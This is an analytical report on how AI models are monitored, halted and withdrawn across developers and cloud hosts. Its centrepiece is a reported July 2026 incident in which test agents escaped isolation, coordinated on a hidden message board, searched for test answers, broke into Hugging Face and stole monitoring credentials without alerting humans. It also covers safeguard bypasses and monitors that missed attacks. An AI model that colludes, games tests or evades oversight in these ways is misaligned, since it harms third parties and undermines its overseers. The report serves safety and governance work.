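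Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable 5 over concerns about Anthropic's retention policy, which allowed Anthropic to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

Securosis also objected that Anthropic, as a US company, might have to give foreign customers' data to the US government. This is a fair concern, but AWS is a US company too, so the switch to AWS review does little to address it. The complaint about the launch is harder to answer, because AWS gave security teams no warning and a single command could turn on data sharing for a whole account.

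The safety argument for letting a developer retain customer data is that a host sees only its own customers and may know little about how a particular model fails. A developer can compare accounts across several platforms and recognise new ways around its safeguards. Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, including attacks that used credentials stolen from business customers. It did not say how many of these attempts it would have missed without retention, so outsiders cannot judge how much the customers' loss of privacy improved safety.

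Anthropic accepted AWS's reviewers in place of its own within three months. Perhaps it cared more that somebody examined the records than about doing it itself, or perhaps customers' objections left it little choice. Either way, the change weakens the argument that the developer must read the prompts. The developer still needs to learn what the reviewers find, which on Bedrock now depends on AWS telling it.

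Privacy advocates can object that a 30-day store of confidential prompts is a target for thieves, and that every customer bears this risk because of a few. Anthropic replies that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations on its systems, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. For safety purposes, 30 days may be too short. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case worked for several weeks, so its earliest requests could have been deleted before anyone knew to look for them.

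Companies could ease much of this conflict by exchanging alerts instead of prompts. A developer deciding whether to halt a model needs to know what kind of activity a host found, when it happened, which model version was involved and whether it matches activity elsewhere, but seldom needs the customer's text. To monitor Gemini 4 Argon, Google already turns some prompts into "anonymized shingles", text fragments that its systems can check for patterns. Hosts could compare similar fragments with one another and with the developer. An attacker who reworded every request might still avoid detection, but the four requests about the hospitals would have shared at least one name that this comparison could have matched.

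## Deciding to stop and who has the authority

OpenAI's security staff received an alert about the company's agents two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Both companies have since published accounts of the July 2026 incident, which show in unusual detail how OpenAI decided whether to halt its models.

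### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller share.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. Instead they found ways to leave one another messages on shared internal software and to get online, where they searched for the test's answers. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold those answers. Tasks that may have been impossible seem to have contributed to this behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their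 message board.

Some agents declined to take part. Another paused, writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. None of them alerted a human, as Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive.

### Who noticed and who could act

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), but the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. The next day responders found that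 someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took the software offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

The leaders handling the July outage made their decision without knowing about the message board or understanding its significance, although the company's on-call staff had connected it to the test eight days earlier.

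Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. Its security software, which uses language models to sort warning signs, flagged the break-in. The agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that their last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access.

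Hugging Face could revoke credentials, rebuild its servers and block the agents' connections, but it could not stop the agents, which were running at OpenAI. It also did not know which developer to call. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, left open whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. It used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse the attack because commercial models had refused to help, as their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

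The attack also involved Modal, a cloud computing company. Its chief technology officer told Reuters that the agents had exploited a customer's vulnerable code on Modal's platform, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. Modal could presumably have shut down that customer's workload. This would have closed one route to Hugging Face, but the agents would have looked for another.

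Only OpenAI, and possibly a cloud company, could have stopped the agents themselves. Part of OpenAI's research environment ran in a public cloud, so the owner of those machines might have been able to switch them off. OpenAI's technical report mentions no warning from a cloud company and no request to one.

The two companies first made contact by coincidence on 17 July, when OpenAI, as an ordinary Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this a day earlier.) At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The delay may be partly because the alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. During the delay, agents read 956 stored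 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found one of OpenAI's server names and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just identified. These details were enough to show that both companies were probably investigating the same incident, without either needing to see the other's prompts.

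| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to its first stops on 19 July | 22 days |
| Last agent action at Hugging Face to OpenAI's first stops | 6 days |
| Last agent action at Hugging Face to OpenAI finding the connection | 7 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July to its first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First stops to shutdown of the last known version in the model family | 10 days |

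OpenAI took surprisingly long to halt its own unreleased model. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. Staff then found another saved version that was receiving a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately, but Casar objected that they had only six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not check OpenAI's account of the warnings in May or of its response on 19 July.

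### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

On 10 August, 29 members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions. They asked when the company could have halted the incident, what that would have required, and which rules governed reporting such incidents to its leadership (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

OpenAI answered on 31 August that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company also promised closer monitoring of the tools its models use, but did not supply the logs the members had requested. Casar called the answer insufficient on 2 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work publicly.

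In its post of 26 August, OpenAI says that automated monitors read a model's reasoning and actions, and page researchers and security engineers when they find something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's technical report, the system is meant to send its notifications within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an hour might pass before responders pause the activity.

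A pause by 13:03 UTC on 19 July would still have come well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. Under the new rule, the staff would also need evidence that it was safe to continue the test, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which partly answers when it could have halted the incident. However, its researchers had used what they learned from this incident to improve their monitoring of such behaviour, so the result may not predict how well the monitors would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

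In Anthropic's tests reported with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, a monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A 30-minute limit does not help with an attack that never produces an alert.

OpenAI is also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic halt is easiest to justify for tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. It would be much riskier for a model that hospitals or banks use. It also needs protection from the agents it is meant to stop, since the agents in July obtained credentials for the monitoring tool.

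The procedure depends on OpenAI's own monitors. OpenAI cannot see the prompts sent to its models on Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure, so AWS or Microsoft would normally raise the alert there. OpenAI's 30-minute limit doesn't bind either company.

### Authority inside the developer

Several groups at OpenAI can influence a halt. Responders who are paged may end an experiment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses models and advises the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can block a model's release.

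The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but notes that the committee consists of part-time board members with no known staff. Such a committee can delay a release planned for next month, but it is less suited to deciding how to respond to an alert early on a Sunday morning. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June.

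OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers models used only inside the company and calls for development to stop if a model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for failing to follow the other, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, but it mostly covers models released to outsiders, according to Not For Private Gain. The model behind the July incident was internal, so the framework with the clearest legal force may not have applied to it.

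After the incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This suggests that staff were unsure in July who had this authority. The plan lists OpenAI's security and safety teams among those that must respond, but gives no role to the companies that own the computers.

Anthropic's monitoring can also delay a risky action and alert a human, but Axios reports that the company has focused on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage, not on automatic shutdown. Members of Congress sent Anthropic a similar letter. The company's reply did not address how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

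Deployers need to assign this authority too. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking credentials. The deployer still has to decide which employee may use it. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

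### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose an alert suggests that agents using a new model version are breaking into hospitals, and the probability that the alert is right is *p*. Withdrawing that version for a few hours would cost *C* = $10 million, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for an hour. If the alert is right and nobody acts, the harm will be *H* = $500 million. The values of *C* and *H* are invented.

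Stopping the model causes a loss of *C* whether or not the alert is right. Letting it run causes an average loss of *pH*, where *p* is the probability that the alert is right and *H* is the loss if it is right and the model keeps running. Stopping is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*, which here is 2 per cent.

A company that pays the full cost *C* of a halt but bears only a share *s* of the harm *H* has a financial reason to wait until the probability of that harm, *p*, exceeds *C*/(*sH*). A developer might bear 40 per cent of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers, while a host with an indemnity from the developer might bear 5 per cent.

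| Who decides | Cost of halting | Share of harm borne | Harm borne | Stops when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | $10 million | 100% | $500 million | 2% |
| Developer | $10 million | 40% | $200 million | 5% |
| Host | $10 million | 5% | $25 million | 40% |

If both companies examine the evidence and put the probability of danger at 15 per cent, the developer will stop the model and the host will leave it running, because they have different amounts to lose.

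Contracts can change the result by changing what a halt costs the host. If the developer kept paying its bills during a halt and promised not to sue over an honest mistake, the host's cost might fall to $1 million and its threshold to 4 per cent. But if stopping the model exposed the host to more than $25 million in damages, its threshold would rise above 100 per cent, and it would lose money by stopping even a model it knew to be dangerous. CoreWeave could face something like this under its contract with OpenAI. A host that wanted its machines back for a competing model, however, might profit from a halt even on very weak evidence.

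The choice also depends on how long an investigation takes. Suppose the $500 million of harm builds up steadily at $20 million an hour, and an investigation will show for certain whether the alert is right. Stopping at once costs $10 million. Investigating for *t* hours, then stopping only if the danger is real, costs an average of 0.15 × (20*t* + 10) million dollars when *p* is 15 per cent. Half an hour of investigation therefore costs $3 million on average, which is less than stopping at once. Five and a half hours, about as long as OpenAI took on 19 July, costs $18 million. The two options cost the same when the investigation takes about 2 hours 50 minutes.

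If the harm is gradual, this supports a short investigation with a firm deadline, which is roughly what OpenAI has adopted. But an agent that could wipe a hospital's records in ten minutes would leave no time to investigate.

The calculation is also hard to use for the worst dangers. If *H* were $1 trillion, the threshold would be one in 100,000. No existing monitor could reliably distinguish a probability that small from zero, so a company that followed the formula would halt its models constantly. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

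Stopping one test in June would have taken little time and money, so cost was probably not the main obstacle. Even a small chance of serious harm would have justified stopping it. The staff may have thought there was almost no chance of such harm, since the agents were supposed to be attacking software inside a closed environment. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning.

Waiting made the halt much more expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted two days later, according to Not For Private Gain.

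### Who should decide

The argument for giving the developer authority to halt a model is that it knows the model best. Its staff can tell a strange result from a familiar bug, and they are likely to know a narrower fix than switching off machines. In July, nobody else could have found and shut down the various versions of the research model.

But OpenAI also had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time it let testing continue or soon resumed it. Developers have commercial reasons to keep going, and a person who has watched many harmless failures may expect the next one to be harmless too. Anthropic and Meta have also lost track of models, which gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Knowing the model best is therefore enough only if the people who know it can reach someone who will act.

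A host can judge the model without having to admit that its own product is faulty. This matters most if the developer refuses to act or an intruder has taken over the developer's systems. But a host usually sees less, bears less of the harm and may have promised not to interfere. It may also not be very independent. SpaceX, for example, competes with Anthropic and earns money from it.

In July, the useful outside judgement came from the victim, Hugging Face. It bore much of the harm and risked little by disconnecting an intruder from its own network, so it had good reason to act quickly. But although it had the most to lose, it had no control over the agents.

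Letting the first party to see the danger stop the model would be faster. Hugging Face cut off the agents six days before OpenAI began stopping them. But wrongful halts become more likely when many parties can act alone. If three companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly halting a model after a harmless alert, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14 per cent. With 20 companies it is 64 per cent. If a model were sold through several clouds to thousands of deployers, the most cautious company could halt it. Requiring the developer and host to agree would prevent many of these mistakes, but would let either of them block a necessary halt.

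Who has the authority to halt a model should depend on how much the halt would affect and how easily it could be reversed. Whoever sees the danger first should be able to temporarily block an account, connection or workload they control without asking anyone. The developer can best judge whether the fault affects every user, so it should normally decide whether to withdraw a version everywhere, unless a government overrules it. Someone outside the team that wants to continue should approve the restart. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July deserved at least as much scrutiny as its decision on 27 June not to stop.

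OpenAI's 30-minute rule could be extended to cases in which the host is worried and the developer is slow to respond. The host would send the developer its evidence and, if the developer could not show within half an hour that the alert was false, the host could pause the workload. CoreWeave's published contract with OpenAI does not give CoreWeave that right.

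## Withdrawing a model from every platform

After someone with the authority decides to withdraw a model, other people have to shut it off on every platform that sells access to it. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, to comply with a government order. Neither model was out of control, but the practical work of withdrawing one that was would be much the same. Outsiders recorded parts of this withdrawal to the minute.

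Fable and Mythos are two names for one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On launch day, customers could get Fable from Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, according to Ashley's *Claude Fable 5 Is Most Consequential Where Software Is Built* (2026). Resellers and coding tools also offered it, through one or more of those five services.

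### From the order to the last answer

The directive barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. It reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, leaving aside whether export-control law supported it.

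The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called this "the path of least resistance" on a service that many customers share. Blocking foreign network addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

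| Event | Eastern time | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the directive | 5:21 pm, 12 June | – |
| Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min |
| A user still has access to Fable | 9:01 pm | 3 h 40 min |
| AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min |
| The same user's last successful API request | 9:58 pm | 4 h 37 min |
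| His first failed request | 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min |
| Netlify, a reseller, posts a notice that requests are failing | 4:25 am, 13 June | 11 h 4 min |

Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the notice, with a time stamp of 01:26 UTC on 13 June, in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". A second monitoring service, IsDown, recorded the same time in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notice therefore came just over four hours after the directive. But access on Bedrock could have ended before or after the notice, which doesn't give the time of Anthropic's request.

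On Anthropic's own service, Fable kept answering for more than an hour after Anthropic had announced the suspension. Two copies of the status notice, both titled *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (IsDown, 2026; Pulsetic, 2026), give the time as 00:50 UTC, or 8:50 pm Eastern. The user in the table is Willison, the software developer who recorded Musk's remarks about Colossus 1. He ran a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute, and he describes the results in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

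One person's log shows that at least one ordinary customer could use the model more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic may have been cutting off accounts in stages, in which case other users could have lost access sooner, but a single log is not enough to tell. The public record also doesn't show how much of that time was spent on legal review of the directive and how much on engineering. A company halting its own model for its own reasons could skip the legal review.

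### Google, Microsoft and the resellers

Google published very little about the withdrawal. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable's arrival on 9 June but not its removal three days later. The notes' feed, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (Google Cloud, 2026), has no July entry for its return. Google's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), has no correction. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it would "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry", so access had evidently ended on all three, but the time it ended on Google Cloud is not public.

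The record for Microsoft Foundry is only slightly better. Microsoft announced on 29 June that Claude in Foundry was generally available. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) called the timing awkward because the two newest Claude models were still missing. If Anthropic was already running Fable for Foundry customers itself, as it does now, it could have cut off their access without waiting for Microsoft.

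In a note added to its launch post on 12 June, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced that it had suspended Fable throughout Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). Customers had been able to select the model in ten places, including several code editors, a command-line tool and a phone app.

GitLab, another company that makes tools for programmers, still had Fable as a menu option after the model became unavailable. People who selected it in GitLab's chat got an error, and the services behind the chat recorded high error rates until engineers removed the model from those services, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). The reseller Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

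Some users lost the model mid-task. A commenter on simonw, Willison's newsletter, pasted the message that had interrupted his session and added, "I was on a roll, this sucks". Neither Anthropic's notice nor AWS's covered answers in progress or queued batches.

After Fable was withdrawn, requests to it were not redirected to another model. Before the withdrawal, Anthropic had sent some requests that Fable's safeguards flagged to the older Opus 4.8. It had also used safeguards that users could not see. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on 11 June, it apologised for these and promised to make their diversions visible too. After the withdrawal, Willison received an API error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, but his program would have had to make the switch itself. GitLab's users also had to choose another model by hand.

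### Amazon's part

Amazon, which hosted the model, was also the source of the finding behind the order. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order came after the government "became aware of" the researchers' report.

Press accounts differ on what led to the order. Stanciuc linked it to a different bypass, which a well-known figure had published on X on 10 June. Creators AI's *Fable 5 Shutdown, SpaceX Buys Cursor, OpenAI Recruits McKinsey* accused Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, of triggering the shutdown. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, whose publisher disclosed a tie to Amazon's board, also traced the directive to Amazon's research. Anthropic's account is the best evidence for Amazon's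 role, because Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. That account leaves open whether Amazon gave the report to the government or intended a shutdown.

Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from these results. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard against the technique, so officials probably thought the technique was worth blocking even if it was less serious than they had feared.

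Amazon found this weakness by testing the model, which shows that a host can learn about a model's flaws without reading customers' prompts. Amazon also operated Bedrock, and its standard terms would probably have let it remove a dangerous model the same day. Yet in its notice, AWS described the removal as Anthropic's request. Amazon may not have considered the finding serious enough to stop selling the model, or the researchers and the people who run Bedrock may never have discussed it.

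A shared scale of severity would make such a discussion easier. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for methods of bypassing safeguards. The draft rates a method by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on added ability. For the most severe methods, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but the proposal doesn't set out when a host should take a model down.

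### How repairs spread in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic was serving Claude on several kinds of chip through its own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that commenters quickly pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

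FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* gives the repair dates for three faults. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed a faulty setting that had corrupted answers. The second fault was in the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic removed this fault for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. The third was in the routing logic, which chooses the servers that handle each request. Anthropic corrected it on 4 September but did not finish installing the correction on Vertex AI until 16 September or on Bedrock until 18 September.

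The last date, 18 September, is a day after Anthropic published its postmortem, so it was either a forecast or a later addition. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September. On 12 September, it had told customers there that it saw no "ongoing issues", although the routing correction was not complete until 16 September on Vertex AI and 18 September on Bedrock.

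A repair takes longer than a withdrawal because engineers have to install and test new software instead of simply refusing requests. The two weeks between Anthropic's first fix for the routing fault and the fix reaching Bedrock are therefore a poor guide to how long a halt would take. But if the fault had been dangerous, Bedrock customers would have needed protection during that time. A host in that position should block the faulty version until the repair reaches its own servers, even if the developer's status page shows the fault as fixed.

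### Step 1: List every route

A route is any combination of platform, region, endpoint and model name through which a request can reach the model. The inventory of controls provides a first list of routes, but somebody has to check it on the day of the withdrawal because regions can change within weeks. On 10 June, Fable was available on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. When it came back on 1 July, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it in Northern Virginia and four new regions, but no longer in Stockholm.

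The list should include global and multi-region endpoints, such as those on Google Cloud's page for Fable, products with a model menu, such as Copilot, and every name under which the same weights are sold. If the fault had been in the underlying model, withdrawing Fable but not Mythos would have left the faulty model running for the users with the fewest safeguards.

The developer should check for forgotten routes by asking each host and reseller how many requests the model answered in the hour after the cut-off. Any number above zero means that a route is still open.

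### Step 2: Block new requests

The service that runs the model should block requests for it, because removing the model's name from a menu does not stop programs that send the name directly. Developers can block the model immediately on their own platforms, and they should contact the other hosts at the same time rather than after they finish.

A request to a host needs to specify the exact model identifiers, the regions, any exempt customers, and a deadline for the host to confirm. "All users in all regions" is a good instruction because it is unambiguous. AWS nevertheless filed its notice only under Northern Virginia, so a customer who watched only the Stockholm region's status might have missed it.

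When this step fails, the model keeps answering after the announced time, as it did for Willison. If some accounts or regions get answers and others get errors, the block has probably reached only part of the service.

### Step 3: End jobs and agents already running

Blocking new requests will stop an agent at its next step. It may not stop a long answer that the model has already begun, a batch that a customer submitted earlier, or a program that the agent started on another machine. The operator of the service has to cancel the answer and the batch. Only the deployer, or whoever owns the other machine, can stop the program.

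Microsoft had advertised Fable for coding projects that "stretch across days and stages", so some customers probably had long tasks under way on the Friday evening. A sudden halt can leave such work in a bad state, for example with half a database moved and the old copy deleted. Deployers should check what each agent was last doing before they let another model continue the work.

The signs that a withdrawal has failed are in different companies' records. The host or developer may see the model still producing text after the cut-off, or a batch job finishing an hour later. A deployer may see files changing or network connections opening when its agent has made no successful request to any model.

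### Step 4: Turn off aliases and fallbacks

An alias or a fallback can bring a withdrawn model back into use. An alias is a name, such as "latest", that a platform connects to a particular version. A fallback is a second model or route that software tries when the first one fails.

A fallback can also send work to a different model with the same fault. Anthropic directed Fable's users to Opus 4.8, which was reasonable because the order did not cover Opus, but Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus could find the same vulnerabilities. If the behaviour in Amazon's report had been dangerous, the recommended replacement would have kept it available. A developer should test a replacement for the fault that caused the withdrawal before recommending it.

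In a separate case, over a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, LLM Gateway, a company that passes requests on to several suppliers, handled its own suspension of Fable well. According to LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, it closed both its Anthropic and Bedrock routes, made direct requests return a clear error, and stopped its software from choosing Fable as a fallback.

A deployer whose software switches models automatically may keep getting plausible answers and never learn that a model was withdrawn, so the deployer should check the model name recorded with each answer. GitLab's software had no other model to switch to, so the withdrawal caused obvious errors.

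### Step 5: Confirm with test requests

Someone outside the team that made the change should send requests over every route on the list from an ordinary customer's account. An error alone does not show that the block worked. From about 12 June, before the withdrawal, a fault in the code editor Cursor caused requests to Fable to fail, while users who called Anthropic directly with the same key got answers, as they described in *Claude-fable-5 fails with routing_unsupported (requires non-ZDR provider policy)*. Someone testing only through Cursor could have concluded that Fable had been withdrawn when it was still running.

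The tester therefore needs three results for each route. A request to the model should succeed before the block, which shows that the route worked. After the block, the same request should return the expected error while a request to another model succeeds, which rules out a general outage or a bad key. On 1 July, after Fable had returned to Bedrock, Classmethod still got a "does not exist" error in five regions through one of Bedrock's endpoints, so that error alone doesn't show whether a model was withdrawn or the endpoint doesn't carry it.

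A single refused request is also weak evidence that the block has reached every server. If a fraction *f* of requests would still reach a server that answers, the chance that *n* independent test requests are all refused is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers should send enough requests to make this chance small.

| Share of requests still getting through | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
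|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A script can send 299 tests in seconds, while sending them at Willison's rate of about one a minute would take roughly five hours. The tester should use several accounts, in case the platform keeps sending one account to the same servers. Tests should also continue for at least a day, since an automatic restart or a restored backup could undo the block. If any test gets an answer, the tester should report the route and the request's ID to whoever runs that route.

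### Step 6: Tell customers

Customers need to know which models are affected, when access ended, what they can use instead and whether retrying will help. Software often repeats a failed request as if the fault were brief. After reading Anthropic's statement, tokenmixai concluded in *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* that this was not a normal outage, but a program can't be relied on to detect the difference. The error should therefore identify the withdrawal as deliberate.

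In an emergency, the developer should block the model before announcing the withdrawal, because a warning gives anyone misusing the model time to finish. It can then publish both the time it ordered the withdrawal and the time tests confirmed it. Anthropic's single notice at 8:50 pm gave customers a time that was wrong for at least one of them.

If this step fails, customers will report errors they can't explain. Netlify's notice about failing requests, recorded in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), appeared more than six hours after Willison lost access. Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, although Fable stayed off for another 16 days. Anthropic kept its own incident open for 19 days, the longest in a year according to Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*. A deployer's software would have met more errors if it had been set to resume work when Netlify's status page showed the incident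 as resolved.

### Step 7: Set conditions for return

The developer should write down what must change before the model returns, who will check the changes and who can approve the return. Otherwise, pressure to restore a popular product will tend to determine the decision. In June the government had the final decision and let the models return in stages. It approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

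The main change was a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, which went to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that some users soon complained that Fable had become worse. A condition for return should state how many harmless requests the safeguard may flag, or a company may later loosen it to please customers without anyone's agreement.

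Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model itself had not changed. Fable would therefore answer ordinary questions just as well if a host restored it without the new classifier, so a test prompt like "hi" would not reveal the omission. Before reopening access to everyone, each platform has to run requests that the new classifier should block and give the developer the results.

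Anthropic planned to restore its own services on 1 July and the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible" afterwards. By 2:50 am Eastern time that day, Classmethod was already getting answers through Bedrock's US route. Bedrock's global route failed, with an unexplained server error from Virginia and an error about data-retention settings from Tokyo. A missing customer setting in the Tokyo region may have caused the second error, but Classmethod could not identify the cause of either. A deployer should test each route separately and leave its work on the replacement model until the route it intends to use has passed.

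## When the ordinary controls do not work

To stop a model on rented machines, an operator signs in, reaches the control plane over a network and sends a command, which the control plane passes to the servers. A failure at any of these stages can leave the model running with nobody able to stop it. Postmortems of large outages are the best public evidence of how this happens, because they describe engineers trying to send urgent commands to machines that did not accept them.

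The engineers mostly wanted to restart services, which takes longer than stopping them, so their recovery times may overstate how long a halt would take. The times may also understate it, because nothing was working against the engineers, as a misbehaving agent with stolen credentials might.

### Locked out of the control plane

OpenAI manages its servers with Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to groups of machines called clusters. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring tool on all of its clusters. In the largest ones, the tool made so many resource-intensive requests that the Kubernetes control plane stopped responding, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Alerts went off at 3:13 pm Pacific time, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16 pm. Removing the tool would fix the problem, but engineers needed the control plane to remove it.

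The engineers tried three remedies at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the control plane so it could catch up, and giving it more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 pm, 80 minutes after they had found the cause, and the last at 7:38 pm.

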